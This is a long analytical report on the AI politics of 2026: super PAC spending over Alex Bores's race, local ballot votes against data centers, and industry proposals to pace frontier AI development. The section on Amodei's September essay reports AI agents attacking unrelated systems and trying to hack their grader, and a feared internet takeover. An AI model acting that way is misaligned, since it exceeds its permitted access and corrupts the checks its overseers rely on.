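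One of these groups was You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by Chris Larsen, a billionaire crypto investor. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* put its spending at $1.9 million in early June, when another group, Dream NYC, had spent nearly $600,000. Both groups spent more before the vote, as did Public First. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent only $3.9 million on the race by June 9, according to the PAC's report to the FEC (2026). If Public First used mainly this super PAC, it spent about $9 million in the last two weeks.

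The race was only partly the proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic that headlines described. OpenAI's president helped pay for the attacks on Bores, but the company does not appear in Leading the Future's filings. Anthropic donated to Public First's nonprofit but did not allow it to spend the money on elections. A crypto investor with no obvious connection to either company paid for a noticeable share of Bores's support.

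The description still hurt Bores. Newsday reported that his rivals had adopted Leading the Future's claim that he was a tool of OpenAI's competitor. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the race had begun with "AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop me", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) also reported that Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, said at a debate that Bores talked about the company attacking him but not about Anthropic or the "crypto billionaire" helping him.

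Lasher won on June 23 with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%. He had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Lasher has a record of supporting AI regulation. He is listed second, after Bores, among the RAISE Act's sponsors, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers. In October, he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, Hashim and Irwin reported. The industry therefore had little to gain from the choice between the two leading candidates.

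### What the attack achieved

Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about who represented Manhattan. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that spending like this is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". The signal was that a legislator who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Before the vote, Molly White similarly told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on federal AI law, so the super PACs were mainly trying to influence other candidates.

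If the spending was meant to deter other legislators, $8 million could be a low price. A state legislator considering an AI bill may remember that the last prominent author of one lost his race, and forget that the winner agreed with him. It is possible that some legislators dropped bills for this reason.

The bills that legislators did write suggest that the deterrent was weak. Connecticut passed a broad AI law while the ads against Bores were running, and by December members of Congress had proposed stricter rules than those Hochul had rejected. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. These politicians had also seen donors defend Bores with more than twice what his opponents spent. Few state legislators could count on that much help, though, and the threat may still deter less well-known ones.

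By July, Leading the Future said it supported the RAISE Act in its final form. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), it had opposed Bores in large part because he wanted the stricter version. Its campaign against him looks more like an expensive mistake than a successful deterrent, because it punished him for provisions that Hochul had already removed and helped replace him with another sponsor of the same bill. It also made Bores nationally known and gave the group's opponents a cause to raise money for.

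Public First outspent Leading the Future by about 60% and still lost, so it had less to celebrate than its supporters sometimes suggest. Kovacevich said it had wanted to show that it could elect "a vocal AI regulation champion". The result is also weak evidence of how much voters care about AI. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. It is hard for either side to win an election on AI alone while it ranks that low.

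### Who pays for the other side

Public First formed in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future, which had started a few months earlier. Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs its nonprofit, Public First Action. The network supports candidates through super PACs such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. It opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress sets adequate rules of its own.

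Carson's nonprofit said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, and its network had spent about $20 million on candidates by then. CNBC found that every candidate the network had backed by early July had won, except Bores, but the earlier caution about win rates applies to both sides.

Public First's network campaigns for transparency from AI companies but is less open about its own donors than Leading the Future's main super PAC. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Jobs and Democracy raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about $19.5 million (94%) of it from Public First's own organizations. The nonprofit is a dark money group, so the network does not disclose where most of its election money comes from.

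Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the nonprofit in February 2026, nearly seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. It gave more in July, apparently another $20 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic bars the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, and a spokesman told CNBC that the February donation could pay only for educating the public about AI policy.

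The restriction requires other donors to pay for ads supporting candidates. But if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its unrestricted donations on elections. Educational ads about AI safety may also help candidates who campaign on the issue. Since the other donors are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much difference the restriction made.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his $1 million directly to a super PAC, so the money can pay for election ads. Some AI company employees also gave openly. Jan Leike, who leads safety research at Anthropic, gave Jobs and Democracy $100,000, and Todor Markov of Meta's superintelligence lab gave $50,000. Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions to Bores's own campaign by early June. Carson told CNBC that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also donated to Public First.

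Newer groups joined in the autumn. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by some OpenAI employees, reported $1.65 million in new donations in October and had by then spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, announced $4 million in spending the same month. Although Bores had lost, Public First meanwhile gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a legislator known for AI safety laws who was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco.

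Like the OpenAI employees who backed Guardrails Alliance, Anthropic's founders and staff own shares in the industry they want regulated, which the entrenchment claim does not easily explain. However, none of the laws they defended in New York or California would have slowed development, so their donations do not show whether they would also donate to support a law that reduced the value of those shares.

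### Whether Anthropic is buying rules that suit it

Leading the Future's accusation against Bores reflected a broader suspicion that Anthropic promotes regulation to hurt its competitors. White told Michigan Public that the two networks' hostility "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already publishes safety plans and test results. A law that makes everyone do so adds little burden for Anthropic and removes any advantage its rivals gain by doing less.

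The RAISE Act is weak evidence for the charge. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), a month after the legislature passed the bill. Bores had shown drafts to leading AI companies, so Anthropic may have influenced the bill before then. But the original Act would have exposed Anthropic to the same $30 million penalties as its rivals. Its ban on releasing dangerous models would have applied most often to the developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic. OpenAI also supported the version that Hochul signed, which it probably would not have done if it expected the law to give Anthropic an advantage.

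Anthropic said it made its February donation because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposed to regulation. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's efforts to pass state laws. Both accounts fit the dates, since Anthropic lobbied for state rules before Leading the Future existed, and Leading the Future raised its election money first.

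Neither account settles what Anthropic wants from the rules, but its draft federal bill is better evidence than its donations. The bill would require evaluations but let the evaluators certify themselves, whereas a company trying to burden its competitors would have wanted demanding outside audits. Anthropic also gave millions to Public First, which it would have had no reason to do if it were trying to escape regulation. This suggests that Anthropic sincerely wants regulation and prefers the kind it would find easiest to follow.

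## Votes and moratoria on data centers

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are the part of the AI industry that people are most likely to live near. The United States has more than 4,000, and companies have proposed or started over 3,000 more, according to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026). If the entrenchment claim is right, the workers and towns that earn money from data centers should defend them. Construction unions did so with some success in state legislatures. But in November 2026, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

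### Who gains from construction

Construction unions have been the industry's most effective local allies. In 2026 they helped defeat bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026). In Colorado, Democratic state senator Cathy Kipp added tax breaks to her bill to win the unions over, but they still opposed it and she withdrew it in May. Maine's unions supported a bill to study restrictions on data centers but withdrew their support after lawmakers added a temporary ban on building them. Governor Janet Mills then vetoed the bill.

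AI companies have worked to keep construction unions as allies. In March 2026, OpenAI and North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of construction unions, announced a joint effort on labor standards and apprenticeships. Microsoft expanded a training partnership with NABTU in April. Under an agreement with Meta, NABTU's local affiliates train workers for data center jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers*. Levy (2026) writes in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that these alliances are redrawing political lines. The unions usually side with Democrats, who have proposed many of the limits on data centers.

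This is the best evidence so far that AI's growth creates defenders outside the industry. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, told Plautz that construction is "about a string of temporary jobs". A worker who finishes one data center needs another to build, so even a pause that left every existing data center running would leave union members with less work. Barnett's plan for a slowdown would therefore protect people who use AI but not the workers who build its data centers.

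However, the unions need construction more than they need AI, and building power lines or hospitals would also employ their members. Lawmakers can sometimes win their support with labor rules. A New Jersey bill that makes data center tax breaks depend on wages and labor standards moved quickly after a carpenters' union lobbied for it.

Utilities gain from data centers because regulators generally let them earn a return on their grid investments, and a huge new customer gives them a reason to invest. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that an Exelon subsidiary spent $460,000 in one quarter lobbying on energy policy, including the growth in demand from data centers. Landowners gain when officials rezone their land for data centers, as Frederick County, Maryland, did with 838 acres. Landowners and their allies mostly act through zoning applications and lawsuits. In Marana, Arizona, a group filed a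 petition against a 600-acre project and then tried to withdraw the petition. When the town refused, Fremont Peak Properties sued to have it withdrawn.

Local governments hope for tax revenue, but states and cities often give up much of it to attract a project.

### Two projects in Wisconsin

*AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans a $15 billion data center in Port Washington, a small city north of Milwaukee. Wisconsin cities can put a large project in a tax incremental district. The city pays for roads, pipes and other public costs, and new property taxes from the district repay those costs before schools and the county receive a share, so residents may wait years for the revenue.

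In April 2026, Port Washington voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for future districts with a value or cost above about $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) describes the vote as a response to unwanted construction. The vote came too late to stop that construction, and OpenAI still planned to build there in September.

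In Janesville, the developer Viridian Partners proposed 11 data center buildings on city-owned land where General Motors had made vehicles until 2008. Ballotpedia (2026) gives an estimated cost of $8 billion and a capacity of 800 megawatts. At full power, the buildings would use about as much electricity as 650,000 average American homes. In November, voters passed a measure requiring a referendum on any development on the site that costs more than $450 million, so this project would need one.

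Jobs are a weak part of such offers. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has proposed standards that would require a data center developer to create at least 200 construction jobs. An $8 billion project that met only this minimum would create one job for every $40 million spent. A project as large as Janesville's would probably employ many more builders, but few people would work there after it opened, while the old car plant had employed thousands.

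### What voters decided in November

More than half of the 41 measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes most of the results.

| State | Measures | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Five cities and villages banned data centers outright, and four banned those using over 25 megawatts. The other measures also went against data centers. |
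| Illinois | 7 | Some communities backed moratoria on construction or other limits. Others rejected advisory questions in favor of data centers. |
| California | 1 | One community banned data centers. |
| Florida | 1 | Edgewater wrote a ban into its city charter. |
| Nevada | 1 | Boulder City refused to allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley. |
| New Jersey | 1 | One community rejected an advisory question in favor of data centers. |
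| Wisconsin | 1 | Janesville required voter approval for large projects on the old car plant's site. |
| North Dakota | 1 | Harwood rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. |

Harwood was the only place where the vote favored data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts 13 states with such votes instead of 10, possibly because it includes votes from earlier in the year.

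The strongest reaction was in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data center. Residents approved a ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc puts the project's cost at $1 billion and its capacity at up to 1,400 megawatts. That much capacity would cost $14 billion at Janesville's cost per megawatt, so the $1 billion probably covers only a first phase.

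Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 measures, but the places that voted are not a representative sample of American towns, because opponents chose to collect signatures where people were already angry. Some of the measures were advisory, so officials may ignore them. But the margins were large. Ruddock reports that Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton, all in Ohio, each passed their measures with more than 70% of the vote.

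National polls show that the opposition extends beyond these towns. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a data center nearby in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear plant nearby. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposition that month and 61% by the summer. The two polls may have offered different answer choices, so the increase within Annenberg's is more informative than the gap between them.

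In an NBC News exit poll in November, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The 56% figure is probably too high, since people asked directly about an issue tend to say it matters. AI ranked much lower when Blue Rose Research had people compare it with other issues.

### Why opponents organize faster than supporters

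Olson's theory predicts that a few companies with a lot at stake will beat a large public with little at stake. A fight over a data center can reverse these positions. Neighbors face noise, construction traffic and pressure on their water supply, so each has a strong reason to attend a meeting. The people who benefit from the AI are spread across the country and would get the same service if the company built somewhere else, so hardly any of them will attend a zoning hearing in Ohio.

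Local petitions also need relatively few signatures. In Wilmington, Ohio, 1,122 valid signatures were enough to challenge the rezoning for a $6 billion data center. In Mason, Michigan, opponents who considered a local data center ordinance too weak submitted 700 signatures, and the city council repealed it before a vote. A statewide ban in Ohio would have required 413,487 signatures. Matter News reports that Conserve Ohio, the group behind the proposed ban, turned to local petitions while it aimed for the 2027 ballot. Ten cities and villages then changed their charters with its support.

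The drawbacks also tend to arrive before the benefits. Residents learn of a project when a developer asks for rezoning, long before the town collects any tax. In Gallup's follow-up survey, half of those who opposed a local data center mentioned its heavy use of resources such as water and energy, while 55% of those who favored one mentioned jobs. But construction workers often live in other towns, so they cannot vote on the project.

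Few opponents gave AI itself as their reason, so this movement overlaps only partly with the AI safety movement. A company that used less water and supplied its own power could satisfy many of these opponents while developing AI just as fast.

Local opposition could weaken after a data center opens, which would help the industry. The construction noise ends, and the town may start to rely on the tax revenue. Neighbors who fought the data center might then oppose closing it. The 2026 votes mostly concerned unbuilt data centers, so they don't show whether towns come to depend on existing ones.

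### What each side spent

No national total appears to exist for spending on the 41 measures, and the nearest figures are for advertising. Build American AI, the dark money group allied with Leading the Future, spent at least $2.54 million on television ads in Ohio, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). Voters still sided against data centers in all 21 of the state's local votes.

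The Data Center Coalition, the largest trade association for data centers, has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026) reported in July that North Carolina Connects had spent nearly $370,000 on television ads in one month. Moore found that the groups' ads in five states had received nearly 54 million views on YouTube. View counts don't measure whether the ads changed anyone's mind, and Annenberg found that opposition rose during the same summer.

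In races for governor and Congress, campaigns and outside groups spent over $45 million from January through August 2026 on ads that mentioned data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Most of the ads were critical. Supporters of the two parties spent almost equal amounts. Candidates whom the AI industry supported also ran critical ads. The political committee of Byron Donalds, Leading the Future's choice for governor of Florida, paid over $2.5 million for an ad promising to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates".

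### Moratoria and the industry's response

By June 2026, state lawmakers had introduced more than 300 bills to rein in data centers, including proposed bans on new construction in 11 states. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Industry advocates feared this would encourage other Democrats, according to Long and Webb (2026) in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*. Seven months earlier, Hochul had rewritten the RAISE Act, a technical law on AI models, largely as the industry wanted. The industry had much less influence over data centers, which voters could see.

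Republican officials also made concessions to opponents of data centers. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium on construction. Georgia's incoming governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for a pause. Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has too, so the state may adopt the ban that Mills vetoed.

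In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data center construction, but Congress has not passed one. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NPR that the federal government "doesn't really play a role" in permitting data centers. A national ban would therefore need a new federal law, whereas a governor can sometimes act through an agency that already issues permits.

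In response, the industry group Build American AI said on August 31 that it had about $50 million and would campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It also launched Building the Future, a super PAC for state and federal races, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The super PAC was best known for supporting the losing Republican in South Carolina's Senate race. Build American AI had called Colorado, Georgia and Texas models for handling data centers, but two months later voters in Georgia and Texas elected governors who wanted to pause construction.

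The group mainly argues that communities will accept data centers if companies pay for what they use. The Data Center Coalition goes further in its ads, claiming that data centers "are paying their own energy costs". Whether that is true depends on which costs are counted. A company can pay for all the electricity it uses while other customers help pay for the power plants and transmission lines that utilities build to serve it. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, told Moore that in most cases before regulators, new power plants are "distinctly not being covered". A promise to protect household bills therefore needs to include new plants and lines, and regulators need a way to enforce it.

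Republican strategists doubted that the industry was doing enough. In August, the party's Senate campaign committee warned AI companies in a memo that if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost and data centers were blamed, politicians "will not go near the next one". Sherrod Brown, who called Husted "the face of data centers", beat him in November. Democrats won many races that night, so data centers may not have decided this one, but judging by the memo, many politicians will probably think they did.

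### How much a limit on buildings would slow AI

The states whose new governors may restrict construction hold a large share of planned data center capacity. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) calculates this share from a database of projects. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) gives a similar share, and Goldman Sachs estimated it at about 45%. These figures overstate the likely loss, because developers never build some of the projects they plan. Thomas expects pauses in some of the largest markets but no end to the data center boom.

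The pauses may also be short. Hinojosa wants hers to last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. She takes office in January 2027, and the legislative session ends midyear. The moratorium would last about five months if lawmakers pass those laws by then, but it could last much longer if they don't, because the legislature normally meets only every other year.

The effect of a pause depends largely on whether it covers projects already under construction. Two such projects in Texas have a combined planned capacity of more than 8,000 megawatts, about ten times that of the Janesville proposal. The larger one, Nexus Hubbard, is mostly for Anthropic. Stopping work there could directly delay a frontier developer, whereas refusing new permits would have little effect on computing power for a year or more.

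Companies can also build elsewhere. A labor coalition in Colorado warned that Kipp's bill would push projects into Wyoming. The coalition was lobbying against the bill and had reason to exaggerate, but a model trained in Wyoming works just as well in Colorado. Moving still takes time, because a large data center needs land, power and a grid connection, which become harder to find with each new state that limits construction. A national moratorium would stop companies from moving to another state, though they could still build abroad.

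Even then, AI development would slow less than construction. Developers use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers, so if chips became scarce, a company could raise prices or limit customers' use and keep training its next model. Researchers could also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett's plan avoids these problems by limiting training runs and some research directly, which a ban on new buildings does not do. Such a ban also makes existing data centers more valuable to their owners.

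## The 2026 calls to slow development and who opposed them

A ban on new data centers would slow AI development only indirectly. In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI industry began asking for limits on development itself. Employees published a letter in July, the leaders of several frontier developers backed a slower pace in September, and on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for waiting periods and a power to block training. The entrenchment claim implies that these people would resist such limits, since the value of their shares depends on fast growth.

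### The employees' letter

On July 28, a group of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research and programming that produce better AI systems.

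*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the letter's signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter. The number of signatures later rose to 1,324, according to Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. The signatories are a tiny share of these companies' employees, but they include people who run the research that the letter is about.

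The letter doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the request and calls it preparation for future coordination. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The letter says the world lacks the means to pace progress across all the leading companies, but doesn't specify them. Barnett's plan gives an idea of them, since it depends on monitored data centers and on governments checking each other's compliance.

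The employees asked for tools first, which left open whether anyone should use them. But an industry determined to prevent any slowdown would have good reason to oppose even the tools, because they would make it possible to enforce a later limit.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies turned to government. Two developers may both prefer a slower race, but if one slows down alone, the other takes its customers and builds the dangerous model anyway, so both keep racing. A law that binds them both would solve this problem. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a slowdown while refusing to start one, but an insincere company can use the same reasoning as an excuse.

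### Amodei's September essay

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter by asking for a slower pace now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Amodei was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

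Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Antitrust law, for example, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.
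3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while dealing with the difficulty of verifying that everyone complied.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous AI from models too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. By 2026, he thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

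According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Altman also wanted an agreement between the United States and China, and said OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), however, described the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington".

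### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

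- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company develops AI. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says only that laws may eventually make sense. In 2024, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Two years later, their chief executives promised outside audits, but no regulator could enforce them.

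The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, and Basu read this as Sacks declaring the job done. The accord could still lead to a law, as earlier voluntary promises led to California's SB 53.

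Trump gave little sign of wanting to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he supported rapid construction of data centers and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but falls far short of an agreement on the pace of development.

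### What the companies asked for in November

The next requests came on November 30, when Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators to their offices. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let the government block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities.

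The speed limit is the clearest slowdown anyone in the industry has proposed. Today, a company that finishes a much stronger model can immediately use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Amodei's proposal would make the company wait 60 to 90 days, giving it and its evaluators time to find problems. Researchers could presumably keep working on the next model with older tools.

The wait's effect would depend on how fast AI research becomes. If a company normally took six months to go from one much stronger model to the next, and the wait stopped all work on the successor, the six months would become eight or nine, making development a quarter to a third slower. The real effect would be smaller because some work would continue. But if AI could produce a successor in a week, the wait would limit the company to about four or five new models a year instead of fifty. The rule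 would therefore have little effect at an ordinary pace but a large one in the runaway case that worries Amodei most. A company could try to avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, so lawmakers would have to define "much stronger" carefully.

Even several such waits would add less time than Amodei's September essay seemed to call for. An extra year would require at least four full 90-day waits, with all work stopped during each one.

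Giving the government power to block models could cause much longer delays. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal to block "the training or deployment" of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The proposal goes beyond SB 1047, which would have let developers train any model and judge for themselves whether releasing it was too risky.

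Amodei still opposes a general pause. He called it "both infeasible and undesirable," arguing that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic has been more open to a pause at other times. According to Scientific American, it floated a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modeled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles, but gave few specifics.

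OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, called instead for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. A developer could still move quickly if its safeguards kept up, but the requirement would still count as a slowdown by Grace's definition.

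The statement does not specify how high the limit is. OpenAI measures it relative to people, so it could rise as people become more capable with AI's help. OpenAI also writes that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

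Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a standard for progress. Perplexity is easy to measure but could miss part of the danger, because later training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal as an agreement among AI companies, but Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure every company complied. The same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", but regulation need not include a slowdown.

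### Who opposed a slowdown

Sacks made the most direct attack, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan could not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use. Sacks is a former venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology and has backed a nonprofit that promotes Trump's AI agenda.

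The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. If audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a company $5 million a year, that would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million. Lawmakers can largely prevent this with a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53, which would exempt nearly all the businesses Sacks described. But it could also exempt dangerous small models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

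The charge of regulatory capture does not fit the waiting period well, because the wait would mainly hold back the developer with the strongest new model while competitors caught up. Blocking models that lack adequate safeguards is more likely to favor large firms. For example, if passing a threshold required a security system that only three companies could afford, only those three could sell the most capable AI. Whether the plan amounts to capture therefore depends largely on what the safeguards cost and who sets them.

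Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, objected to Amodei's role for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that governments can change companies' incentives. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei's September essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good way to persuade a rival to join, but it also means the leading company could expect to keep its lead. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants someone other than the industry to set the pace, so his objection supports stricter public control.

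Nvidia has more reason than the developers to oppose a slowdown. A developer whose competitors also slow down can keep selling its current model for longer and may save money on training, but less training means fewer chip sales for Nvidia. Amodei also wants to combine a slowdown at home with tighter controls on chips for China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on these controls that Amodei supports, including the Chip Security Act. Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips to China. Huang signed the White House accord and told reporters that "safety is how trust is earned". He could support the accord with little risk to Nvidia’s sales, since it restricts neither training nor exports.

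Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor to Leading the Future, has paid for much of the organized opposition to slowing AI. It argued that SB 1047 would hurt startups, and Sacks used a similar argument against Amodei. The firm invests in many smaller developers that might struggle with fixed costs, but it also invests in OpenAI, whose leaders now want limits. Its financial interest is therefore less clear than its political position.

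Meta has been on both sides of the debate. Its chief scientist signed the employees' letter, and Zuckerberg said at the White House that the industry needed to build public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Meta also funds a committee to elect California candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. That spending is compatible with audits under a voluntary accord, but much harder to reconcile with a law that would let officials stop Meta's training runs.

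Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can promise not to use their own new models for research for 90 days, but competitors can start using those models as soon as they are published. A law requiring this wait would have to either delay publication or let competitors avoid the wait by downloading someone else's model. Anthropic has tried to reassure open-weight developers, saying in a statement quoted by Willison that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation in that statement. Such a crackdown would hurt developers that train on other models' output to catch up.

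Trade associations will struggle to agree on a position. TechNet's members, for example, include OpenAI and Google as well as Meta. CCIA and ITI have mainly asked for a single national standard, which could include a strict limit on the pace of development or no limit at all. If these groups fight a slowdown, they may have to oppose public requests from the heads of some of their largest members.

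### What the bills would do to the pace

*The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, describes three frontier AI proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only one would directly allow a limit on the speed of development.

| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Slows a developer only when the government blocks a model |
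| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Delays release, but may leave internal use alone |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Lets the government order a slowdown |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is primarily a safety bill. Whether it slowed developers would depend on how often the Commerce Department used its power to block models.

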